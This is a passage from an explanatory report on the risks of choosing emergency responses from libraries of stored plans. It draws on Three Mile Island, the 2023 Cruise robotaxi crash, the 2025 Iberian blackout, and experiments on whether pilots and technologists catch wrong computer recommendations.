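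The recent record is too short to show how often the system seriously underestimates tsunamis. Counting all four warnings in the table as free of serious underestimates is generous to the Noto forecast. Even then, if the true chance of a serious underestimate were 53 percent, four warnings in a row would avoid one about 5 percent of the time. The system has also changed repeatedly, so warnings from before 2013 provide little evidence about the checks added that year, and those from before 2018 provide little about the new strikes.

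The cases also do not show how well another method would have done. A live simulation in 2011 would have produced low forecasts too if it had started from a magnitude of 7.9. In 2016, a simulation that started from the correct strike might have led to a warning for Miyagi before the wave arrived. The agency's later simulation reproduced the waves closely, but it used offshore wave records, a detailed map of the seabed and settings that researchers had adjusted after the event, so forecasters could not have run the same simulation on the morning of 22 November.

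## The record of fixed responses in nuclear plants, driverless cars and power grids

Nuclear plants, driverless cars and power grids also depend on responses prepared before an emergency, but they don't use a similarity score to choose one. Operators or software diagnose the event and apply the procedure for it, or an automatic rule acts when a measured value crosses a limit. Their accidents are relevant to scenario libraries because any system that relies on prepared responses can apply one to a situation it wasn't made for, however the system chooses it.

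At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, an automatic plan for falling frequency failed to stop a blackout that began with rising voltage.

### Procedures for named accidents

Before 1979, US nuclear plants had emergency procedures for named accidents, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam pipe. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes two weaknesses of this approach. Workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they knew which steps to take. Even with the right diagnosis, the procedure was little help if the equipment it required was unavailable or faulty.

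The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, mechanical malfunctions started it and human errors made it much worse. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls this pressure. The reactor shut down within seconds, as intended, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

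Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes, but the operators soon cut back their flow because the water level in the pressurizer was high and rising. They had no gauge for the level in the reactor, so they used the pressurizer level to judge how much water the whole system held. Their training had also warned them against filling the pressurizer completely, which makes the pressure hard to control. About half the reactor core melted.

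In most leaks, the pressure and the pressurizer level fall together. In this case, the leak was at the top of the pressurizer and water was boiling in the reactor, so the pressure fell while the level rose. The level alone could mean either too much water or far too little, an ambiguity called perceptual aliasing. The operators could have used the pressure and temperature readings to distinguish the two, but they had learned to expect a different pattern from a loss of coolant.

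Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency pumps when the water level in the pressurizer rose. The reactor was running at low power, and they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, before it caused any damage. The operators at Three Mile Island received no new instructions based on the event. In case-based reasoning terms, the industry had not retained the case in a form that operators could use.

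### Procedures for symptoms

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an action plan that called for new emergency procedures. Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues (1981) wrote guidance for the NRC, *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*. The new procedures start from symptoms (the readings that operators can see) and critical safety functions (the few conditions that keep radioactive material contained, whatever caused an accident).

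The guidelines for reactors built by Westinghouse list six functions in order of priority:

1. Keep the nuclear chain reaction stopped.
2. Keep the core cool.
3. Keep removing heat through the steam generators.
4. Protect the reactor vessel and its pipes from cracking.
5. Keep the containment building sealed.
6. Keep the right amount of water in the cooling system.

Operators check each function with a short chart of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. If thermometers just above the core read more than about 650 °C, for example, operators follow a procedure for restoring core cooling. They use the same procedure whether the water escaped through a broken pipe, a stuck valve or a route nobody has thought of.

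Under this approach, the operators at Three Mile Island would have compared the temperature of the water with its boiling point at the current pressure, which would have been easier than working out which accident was under way. Since the water was boiling, the procedure would have required them to keep the emergency pumps running, and they could have looked for the leak afterwards.

Organising procedures by function also reduces the number a plant needs. Any two of 20 named accidents could happen together, which makes 190 pairs, and few plants could write and rehearse a procedure for each. With procedures for each function, operators deal with the most urgent failure first and then move on to the next.

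A general procedure can leave out what matters in a particular accident. When a tube breaks inside a steam generator, for example, radioactive water leaks from the reactor side into the steam system. Operators then have to find and isolate the damaged generator as well as keep the core cool. The Westinghouse guidelines therefore keep specific procedures for accidents that operators can identify, and use the function charts as a check. If a chart shows that an important function is failing, operators leave the specific procedure and restore that function.

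This combination could suit a scenario library. The system would recommend the closest stored plan while crews separately checked a few conditions that every plan must maintain, such as an open escape route and radio contact with everyone on the fire line. If one of these conditions failed, crews would restore it without first finding out why the plan didn't fit. Such procedures also make the "don't know" diagnosis that nuclear engineers tried to automate in the 1990s more useful, because operators can follow them without a diagnosis.

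Symptom-based procedures still depend on working instruments and on accident simulations run in advance, which engineers use to decide which readings should lead to which action. NRC's *Task I.C* records a plan for the regulator to run its own analyses of selected disturbances and compare them with the methods reactor makers used to write the procedures. A scenario library also needs this kind of check with a second simulator. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami cut the power to many instruments, so operators couldn't see some of the readings such procedures require.

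The evidence that the new procedures work better is weak. In a follow-up ten years after the accident, the NRC reported substantial changes in its own practices and the industry's, but the follow-up didn't measure how well operators perform with the new procedures. The absence of core melts at commercial reactors in the United States since 1979 is also weak evidence, because plant owners changed their training, control rooms and equipment in the same period, and core melts were already rare before the reforms. The strongest argument for the procedures is still that operators at Three Mile Island could have protected the core without knowing about the valve.

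### A driverless car pulls over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software chose its response to a collision based on the kind of road user involved, the location of the impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was.

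On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise car and threw her into the car's path. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table follows Exponent's timeline.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
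| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 6 m from its first stop |

The software located the impact using the positions of tracked objects just before it. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg. The leg was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore ordered a pullover, its response to a side impact, rather than the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal one.

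Cruise had built in a cautious default for one of the three inputs. The software treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it didn't matter that it had stopped recognising her as one. It had no such protection against a wrong location. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the car set off to find another stopping place.

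Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent analysis of the two reports, calls this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, the term in automotive standards for when a system works as built but isn't adequate for the situation. Some Cruise staff described tracking the pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not replace methodical safety engineering. If the designers of a scenario library relied on such opinions, the library would not cover events they found too strange to simulate.

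The car's sensors did register signs that something was wrong. One camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the pullover, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped only because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a sign of a malfunction. This check compared the car's motion with normal motion, so it needed no information about pedestrians and could respond to a cause that nobody had listed. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

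The car stopped late and slowly. Nearly four seconds passed between the start of the pullover and the alarm, and the car took another three seconds to stop. It never exceeded 12.4 km/h during the pullover. At its average braking rate after the first impact, it could have stopped from that speed in about 0.8 seconds.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for help before moving. It began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after its first stop, before remote staff connected to it, which they did within five seconds of the impact. Koopman suggests that heavy criticism of Cruise for cars that blocked traffic may have influenced the design. A car that never moves after a collision can cause another crash or obstruct an ambulance, but a short delay while someone checked where the pedestrian was would seldom add much to those risks. Koopman would require this check before any movement,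 which resembles attaching the test "is the bridge open?" to a stored evacuation plan.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 affected vehicles and updated the part that detects collisions. The company reported that with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall report does not explain how the new software distinguishes the two kinds of impact. Replaying the accident can show that the update fixes this case, but not how the software would handle a pedestrian hidden from the sensors in some other way.

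Road tests would have taken a very long time to reveal the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles for a 95 percent chance of encountering one. Cruise made the recurrence estimate in about three weeks by searching its past driving data and simulating similar collisions. It could have run such simulations before the accident if someone had thought of the scenario. The company has since closed, so there is no record of driverless service from which to judge how well the update worked.

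### A defence plan meets rising voltage

Europe's power grids run at 50 hertz (cycles per second). When power stations fail, consumption exceeds generation and the frequency falls. Automatic equipment then disconnects some customers to restore the balance and keep the rest supplied. This response, called load shedding, is a central part of each country's defence plan.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the findings of a 49-member expert panel in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel found many interacting causes and called the blackout the first of its kind because the cascade of failures began with excessive voltage.

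Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage, so grid operators rely on some generators to absorb it. On that day, rising voltage caused generators to disconnect. The reactive power they had been absorbing then stayed on the grid, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect.

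ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing for the press, describes how the blackout unfolded. At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. It lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts one second later. By 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the two countries' grids were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

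The panel found that the defence plans in both countries activated but could not stop the blackout, because its cause was overvoltage. According to Power Magazine's account of the final report, the plans activated as designed. Load shedding could help with the shortage of generation, but rising voltage had caused that shortage, and more generators kept disconnecting. The panel also lists a further loss of reactive-power absorption, by both generators and customers' equipment, among the causes of the collapse. In its briefing, it does not blame load shedding for that loss or for making the cascade worse.

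Other fixed responses did make the cascade worse. Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect their own equipment, but each disconnection could raise the voltage at other sites. According to the panel, many of the settings that trigger disconnection departed from the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Spain's upper limit for normal operation, 435 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt network, was also close to the level at which generators disconnect, so a small rise in voltage could take the grid from normal operation into a cascade.

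Many wind and solar plants followed another fixed rule, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. When their output dropped, they absorbed less, even if the voltage was already rising.

Earlier that day, the grid had also begun to oscillate, and operators in France and Spain followed an agreed procedure to calm it. The procedure worked, but it reduced the flow on transmission lines, which raised the voltage within the permitted range. Because the voltage had been low during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time. Both actions suited the conditions at the time, but together they left the grid less protected when conditions changed.

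The voltage had varied noticeably since 10:30, which gave some warning. In the final cascade, only 24 seconds passed between the loss of generation near Granada and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, notes that voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 percent above its reference value for 16 seconds. That was too short to register on the official scale for classifying incidents, which counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so none was recorded for Spain.

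The panel recommends that defence plans account for fast voltage changes. It also recommends better voltage control and changes to the settings at which generators disconnect. The technology for these changes already exists, but the plans will still need tests against cascades unlike the one in April 2025.

A smaller blackout shows that adding voltage to the plan would not solve every problem. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that was cut off from the rest of the grid after an overloaded line disconnected. Load shedding was the right plan for this kind of emergency, and it activated there too, but the gap between generation and consumption was too large for it and the area collapsed immediately.

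### Warning signs and fallbacks

The three accidents differ in how the wrong response came about and in what could replace it.

| | Three Mile Island | Cruise car | Iberian grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the response was wrong | Operators took a high pressurizer level to mean enough water | Software recorded a frontal impact as a side impact | Load shedding responds to frequency, but the cause was voltage |
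| Sign that it did not fit | Low pressure and boiling water | Legs on camera, slipping wheels | Sharp rise in voltage before the frequency fell |
| What replaced it | Operators closed a backup valve and later restored the water flow | A stop designed for vehicle malfunctions | Nothing before the collapse |
| Later change | Procedures for symptoms and safety functions | New collision-detection software | Recommended defence plans for fast voltage changes |

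A similarity threshold would probably not have caught the error in the Cruise case. The software had a complete description of an ordinary side impact, and a library of stored plans would have returned a close match. A threshold on frequency alone would not have helped the Iberian grid either, because load shedding is meant for falling frequency. In all three cases, the useful warning came from a measurement that had too little influence, or none, on the choice of response. The same was true of the 2011 tsunami warning, which forecasters corrected with readings from the sea.

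Some of these signs appeared only because the response was already failing. The car's wheels, for example, slipped after it had begun to drag the pedestrian. Such signs help only if there is time to change the response. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours. In the Iberian blackout, even a perfect alarm at 12:32:57 would have left only 24 seconds, so any better response would have had to be automatic and prepared in advance.

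The fallbacks also depend on whether doing nothing is safe. A car that has hit someone can usually stay still and wait for a person to check. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and a grid must balance generation and consumption at every moment, so neither can wait. A wildfire is more like the reactor because it keeps spreading while the system abstains, so its fallback has to be something crews can start at once without knowing exactly what kind of fire they face.

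### What accident records leave out

Like the best-known tsunami warnings, these cases are a biased sample that leaves out most of the successes. On 24 July 2021, a fire in southern France disconnected power lines and cut off the Iberian Peninsula from the rest of the European grid. Load shedding stopped the fall in frequency, and operators reconnected the grid in a little over half an hour. This success is much less well known than the failure of the same kind of plan in 2025.

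This bias can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose that, in 10,000 collisions, pulling over prevents 50 further crashes and drags one person. The accident record would contain the dragging but not the 50 prevented crashes. A company that banned pulling over because of that record might cause more harm than it prevented. To choose well, it would need to know what happened after every collision and what would have happened if the car had stayed still.

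The available figures for Cruise are not enough to answer that question. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's summary of its investigation, lists 2,759 reports about how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians or after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and five involved a collision with one. Even if the cars responded correctly in the other four collisions, one error in five is compatible with a true error rate from 0.5 to 72 percent. The summary also omits the number of collisions after which a car pulled over.

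Records can also be wrong about the accidents they include. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving the regulator a false record and would pay a $500,000 fine. The company's first written report, filed the day after the accident, left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the accident did not correct the omission. A case library built from those two reports would have stored the collision without the dragging that made the pullover the wrong response.

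## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong recommendation

If a stored plan is wrong for a live emergency and the software doesn't notice, the last safeguard is usually a person, such as the expert panel in Morsali and Khajavi's wildfire proposal. Experiments with pilots and blood-bank technologists suggest that people don't reliably catch such errors, and that they do better when they think the problem through themselves first. In the most detailed experiment, four out of ten airline pilots accepted a poor route suggested by a computer, but only one in ten chose that route when planning their own. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

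Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to, rather than remove, the problems with its human operators. Designers automate the routine work, so operators get less practice but remain responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest to handle. Researchers now use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a computer's advice in place of one's own judgement or other available information.

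### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of simulated flights that were heading into storms. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They worked with a program that showed weather maps and forecasts, and each used one of three versions:

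- With the sketching version, pilots drew each route point by point, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- With the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- With the automatic version, they had all of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

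Each version had ten pilots, and all 30 worked through the same four cases in the same order. The researchers chose the third case because the computer handled it badly. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, some of them too high to fly over. The computer suggested an eastern route that passed between two severe storms in Texas. This was a poor suggestion because summer storms there can grow quickly and merge, and the program treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, the program proposed a better route to the west. The recommendation depended on a setting, as it did in the wildfire example, where the weights decided between attack and evacuation.

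| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On-request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference between one pilot and four could easily be chance. If the same five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, a random split would put at most one of them in the sketching group about 15 percent of the time. Four out of ten is also compatible with any true acceptance rate from 12 to 74 percent. A study would need about 32 pilots in each group to have a good chance of telling a 10 percent rate from a 40 percent one.

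The first case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, gives better evidence that the computer's suggestion changed the pilots' thinking. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its suggestion, which turned back towards the destination close to the forecast storm. Only two of the ten who sketched chose that route, and six stayed farther north. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Both routes were reasonable, so this case shows that the suggestion influenced the pilots' choices, but not that it did any harm.

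Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, extended the evidence to 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. They found that showing people a suggestion while they are still working on a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. A scenario library could have the same effect, because it is fast enough to show a plan before the duty officer has formed a view of the fire.

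### Looking at alternatives was not enough

The pilots who accepted the computer's poor route had considered alternatives first. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route, more than in any other group. Several rejected the western route only because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They saw no other option, so they returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically.

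One pilot compared the suggested route with the original before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route, rejected it because of the turbulence and accepted the suggestion. In the interview afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route. He knew enough to recognise the better plan but did not use that knowledge when he chose.

Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In the first case, the pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route. To decide where to turn, they zoomed in on the map and saw how close one leg came to the storm, which led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a complete route from the computer looked at it on the national map, where it appeared to clear the storm. A wildfire panel could have the same problem if the screen shows a finished plan on a map of the whole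 region, because reviewers may never look closely at the one road the evacuation depends on.

The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not realise that this applied to the first case until they saw the results. This is a reason to test a display with real users in many scenarios, because even designers who know about the problem in general can fail to see where it will occur.

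Pilots who drew up a plan without a suggestion did not always produce a good one. The pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route did so by deciding which point to fly to next, one point at a time. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole, and he too preferred the western one afterwards. Another pilot in his group went east around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

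### When the suggestion is good

If an interface made people doubt every recommendation, they would also lose the benefit of the good ones. In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet near Chicago, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or south. The winds made the northern route better, and the computer suggested it. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with six of the ten who sketched. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the pilots who sketched had not looked at the wind map.

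Which version is better overall depends on how often the computer is wrong and how much a wrong plan costs. Give the less efficient southern route a cost of 1. In cases like the second, the automatic version saves this cost for 40 percent of pilots. In cases like the third, it leads an extra 30 percent of pilots to a poor route, with cost $c$. If 1 flight in 200 is like the third case, the savings and losses balance when

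$$0.4\times199=0.3\,c,$$

which gives a cost of about 265. If 1 flight in 20 is like the third case, the balance is at about 25. The percentages come from groups of ten, so these are only rough figures. But eight minutes in the air is a small cost, and flying between severe storms could plausibly be hundreds of times worse.

The same calculation shows why a service may be satisfied with a system that is dangerous in unfamiliar emergencies. In 199 out of 200 cases, staff see the computer save them time and find options they would have missed. Most of the harm comes from the remaining case, which may not occur for years.

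### A computer that criticises the user's answer

A computer can also check a person's answer for mistakes after the person proposes it. Researchers tested this in blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. They test the blood against red cells with known markers and infer the antibodies from the pattern of reactions. If they miss an antibody, the patient may receive blood that causes a dangerous reaction.

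*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, published online in 2020) describes a 1990s pilot study of 32 certified technologists that compared two versions of an expert system. One version completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The other monitored the technologist's analysis and pointed out possible errors. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the first version.

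That study compared two kinds of help, so it can't show whether either is better than working alone. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists whose software criticised their work with technologists who had no decision support. Those who used the software had a lower rate of misdiagnosis across four test cases. If the software made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur fewer than five times in a million. Together, the two studies are good evidence that criticism helps in antibody identification, where the software can check each step against known rules.

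Software that critiques a user's answer has an advantage over software that recommends one when the software's rules don't cover a case. A technologist who already has an answer can check a wrong objection against their own reasons, whereas someone who has only the computer's answer has to construct an alternative before noticing an error. The advantage is smaller when the software raises no objection because it has no rule for the case, since the user may take the silence as approval.

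In a fire service, the duty officer could record a brief initial decision, such as "evacuate by the north road", before seeing the stored plan. The system would then show how the two differ, for instance that the stored plan uses the bridge. This takes perhaps a minute and gives the officer a reason to ask whether the bridge is open. The system could also show evidence against the officer's choice, such as that the north road flooded in a similar scenario.

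The blood-bank results don't show that software that criticises a user's decisions would work under pressure. Antibody identification has a correct answer and a sequence of steps that software can follow as the user works. A fire officer may make a first decision in seconds, with few intermediate steps to criticise. The software would also rely on the same scenario library whose match is in doubt.

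### Several plans, confidence and time pressure

As another remedy, Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot has to look at the evidence to choose between them. They offer this as speculation and warn that people may focus on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all the displayed routes are poor.

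The second plan shown from a scenario library has to be a different kind of plan from the first. The three closest scenarios may all have nearly the same plan, and a panel that sees three versions of "attack the fire" could take the repetition as confirmation. Showing the best attack plan next to the best evacuation plan gives the panel a real choice. Both may still be wrong for a fire the library doesn't cover, so the screen should also offer the fallback as an equal option.

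A confidence figure could make matters worse if it is just the similarity score. A panel that sees "97 percent match" may reasonably assume that the plan has a 97 percent chance of working, but in the semantic caches the same score went with very different error rates. Any percentage the system displays should come from checked results at that score, which a library for rare emergencies will seldom have.

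The panel can check the assumptions stored with a plan, such as an open bridge or a wind below 45 km/h, more easily than a similarity score, which shows only how close the match is. Layton and colleagues similarly propose that a computer could warn pilots when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. Either measure would have helped in the third case. However, warnings lose their effect when they appear too often, and most alarms for rare situations are false.

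Time pressure probably makes people more likely to accept the computer's plan, because working out an alternative takes time. The flight-planning study did not vary time pressure, but in its third case, two of the pilots who sketched routes each made six attempts before settling on one. A duty officer with ten minutes to order an evacuation may have time for one attempt or none. In the automatic group, pilots who rejected their only alternative went back to the suggested route, so an officer who runs out of time before finishing any alternative seems even more likely to fall back on the computer's plan.

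This also limits the remedies, since each adds work. A short list of assumptions is probably the least demanding, because staff can write it in advance and the panel can divide it up. Deciding first is also quick if the officer only has to choose the kind of response, not a full plan.

### Fire commanders who notice that something is wrong

The best-known case for trusting experts comes from research on fire commanders. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced commanders about difficult decisions at real fires. In most of these decisions, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and thought of a suitable action, without comparing options side by side. They then imagined carrying out the action and either went ahead, changed it or moved on to another. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

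Recognition also brings expectations about what should happen next, and these can expose a mistake. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what appeared to be a kitchen fire. Their water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about.

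The lieutenant had made a false match himself and caught it because the fire did not behave like the type he had in mind. Designers could help commanders catch false matches by storing expectations with each plan, such as "the fire should slow at the ridge within 30 minutes". Commanders would then know which observation should make them doubt the match and when to look for it.

We can learn from these interviews how experts can catch a mismatch, but not how often they do. Commanders describe decisions they remember and survived, and may reconstruct their reasons afterwards. The lieutenant was also inside the house, where he could feel that the room was too hot. A panel watching a digital twin from a control room can't feel the heat and sees only what the designers chose to display.

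Six of the ten pilots in the automatic group rejected the poor suggestion. One pilot in the on-request group asked for a route free of turbulence and rain and received the eastern one. He then looked more closely at the weather and sketched a western alternative. He compared two versions of it and chose one, provided he could change it later if the storms developed differently. So experts can be a useful safeguard even if they miss many bad plans.

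### Why unfamiliar emergencies are the hardest

An expert's memory works in some ways like a scenario library, so an emergency missing from the library may also be unfamiliar to the expert. Klein and another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, later agreed that people should trust intuition only where a field has regular patterns and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A busy city commander's intuition about house fires meets these conditions fairly well, but a commander's intuition about a fire in a town's first battery warehouse does not. The commander may feel just as sure at the warehouse, because the feeling comes from the fire's resemblance to familiar ones.

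The forecasters who accepted the low magnitude in 2011 had this problem, because the reading matched what they had learned from research to expect. If the panel and the library both draw on the same past events, their agreement adds little evidence.

General experience may not help much either. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of flying he had done. With ten pilots in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect, but they saw no sign that the most experienced pilots reliably caught the wrong recommendation.

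A long run of good recommendations makes a wrong one harder to reject. Suppose an officer has seen the library recommend 50 good plans in a row. With no other information, a standard estimate of the chance that the next plan will also be good is 51/52, or 98 percent. That estimate is sensible if the next fire resembles the first 50. The 50 successes provide almost no evidence about a fire unlike any of them, but the officer has no separate record of how the library performs on such fires.

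The flight-planning study contains a small version of this sequence. Pilots in the automatic group saw acceptable suggestions in the first two cases, which may have made them more willing to accept the poor one in the third. Because every pilot had the cases in the same order, the study can't separate this effect from the difficulty of the third case.

Software that learns from its users can strengthen the pattern. Aerospace America describes Flyways, a program that suggests routes to airline dispatchers and learns from whether they accept or reject them. When a dispatcher rejects a route, the program prompts for a reason, which can reveal a condition missing from its data. An acceptance is harder to interpret, because a dispatcher might accept a poor route when no alternative comes to mind. The software may then record approval and suggest similar routes more readily. The same could happen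 in the wildfire proposal, where the system learns from the panel's changes and so would get no correction if the panel approved a bad plan.

### Adding more reviewers

A panel is safer than one person only if its members can make different mistakes. The table assumes that three reviewers judge independently, and that each accepts a wrong plan 40 percent of the time and rejects a good one 10 percent of the time.

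| Rule for approving a plan | Wrong plans approved | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 35% | 3% |
| All three must approve | 6% | 27% |

A majority vote barely reduces the number of wrong plans, because each reviewer is only slightly more likely to reject one than to accept it. Requiring all three reviewers to accept a plan catches most wrong plans but also rejects about a quarter of the good ones. That may be acceptable where the fallback does little harm, such as keeping a vehicle still, but not where crews would lose an hour.

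Real panels would probably do worse than this, because reviewers who see the same plan on the same screen tend to miss the same things. If they always agreed, three reviewers would be no better than one. A service could make their judgements more independent by giving one reviewer the raw measurements without the recommended plan. That reviewer's position would be similar to that of the pilots who sketched their own routes.

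### From the laboratory to a real emergency

The pilots knew they were taking part in a study and that their mistakes could not hurt anyone. This may have made them less careful than they would be in the air. It may also have made them more alert, because people who have to describe every step aloud to a researcher expect the decision to matter. The study can't show which effect was stronger. Each pilot also worked alone, but on a real flight the crew, the dispatcher and air traffic control all take part in changing a route.

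Bad advice was also unrealistically common. One of the four suggestions was poor, compared with perhaps one in hundreds for a good system in service. People who rarely see bad advice have less reason to look for it, so laboratory studies like this may underestimate how many would accept it. But a real emergency can provide signs that a simulation leaves out, such as smoke in the wrong place or a crew reporting by radio that the road is blocked.

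Control rooms pose further difficulties because staff divide their attention among several screens and events. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta reviewed research on AI in control rooms in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*. They conclude that the AI systems are developing quickly, but that the field still lacks coherent frameworks for designing how staff interact with them and ways to validate those designs with users.

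An emergency service would take a long time to learn from its own incidents whether people catch wrong recommendations. Distinguishing a 10 percent acceptance rate from a 40 percent one requires 32 wrong recommendations in each group. If 1 incident in 200 produces a wrong recommendation, the service would need about 6,400 incidents to see 32. It would also have to recognise afterwards that the recommendation had been wrong, but it would record a success if a bad plan happened to work or crews quietly departed from it.

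## Testing a plan library before it is used

An emergency service has to trigger errors in its plan library deliberately before anyone depends on the system, because the most dangerous ones may appear only once in several years of real incidents. Engineers can replay past events, remove whole groups of scenarios from the library, corrupt the sensor readings and search by computer for the worst cases. They can then run the system alongside the existing service without acting on its advice. A system that passes 1,000 replayed incidents can still choose the wrong plan in a quarter of the fires its library doesn't cover.

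### Replaying past events

A hindcast replays the data from a past event to show what the system would have recommended. It is a good first test because the weather, the sensor readings and the outcome are real, so it can reveal errors in the simulator that a test on simulated fires would miss.

The replay has to supply each reading at the time it originally arrived. The forecast for the 2011 tsunami was low because, in the first minutes, forecasters had an estimate of only 7.9 for the earthquake's magnitude. Engineers would miss this cause if they replayed the event with the final magnitude of 9.0. Archives often keep only corrected values, so testers may have to recover the original messages.

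The test event must also be new to the library. If engineers add a scenario because of a particular fire, the library will probably do well when they replay that fire, just as Japan's revised tsunami library did well on the 2016 earthquake that had prompted the revision. A fairer test uses the library as it stood the day before the event.

The record shows only what happened under the plan that crews followed, so if the system recommends a different plan, engineers have to simulate its outcome. They can check the simulator first by simulating the plan that crews used and comparing the predicted damage with the real damage.

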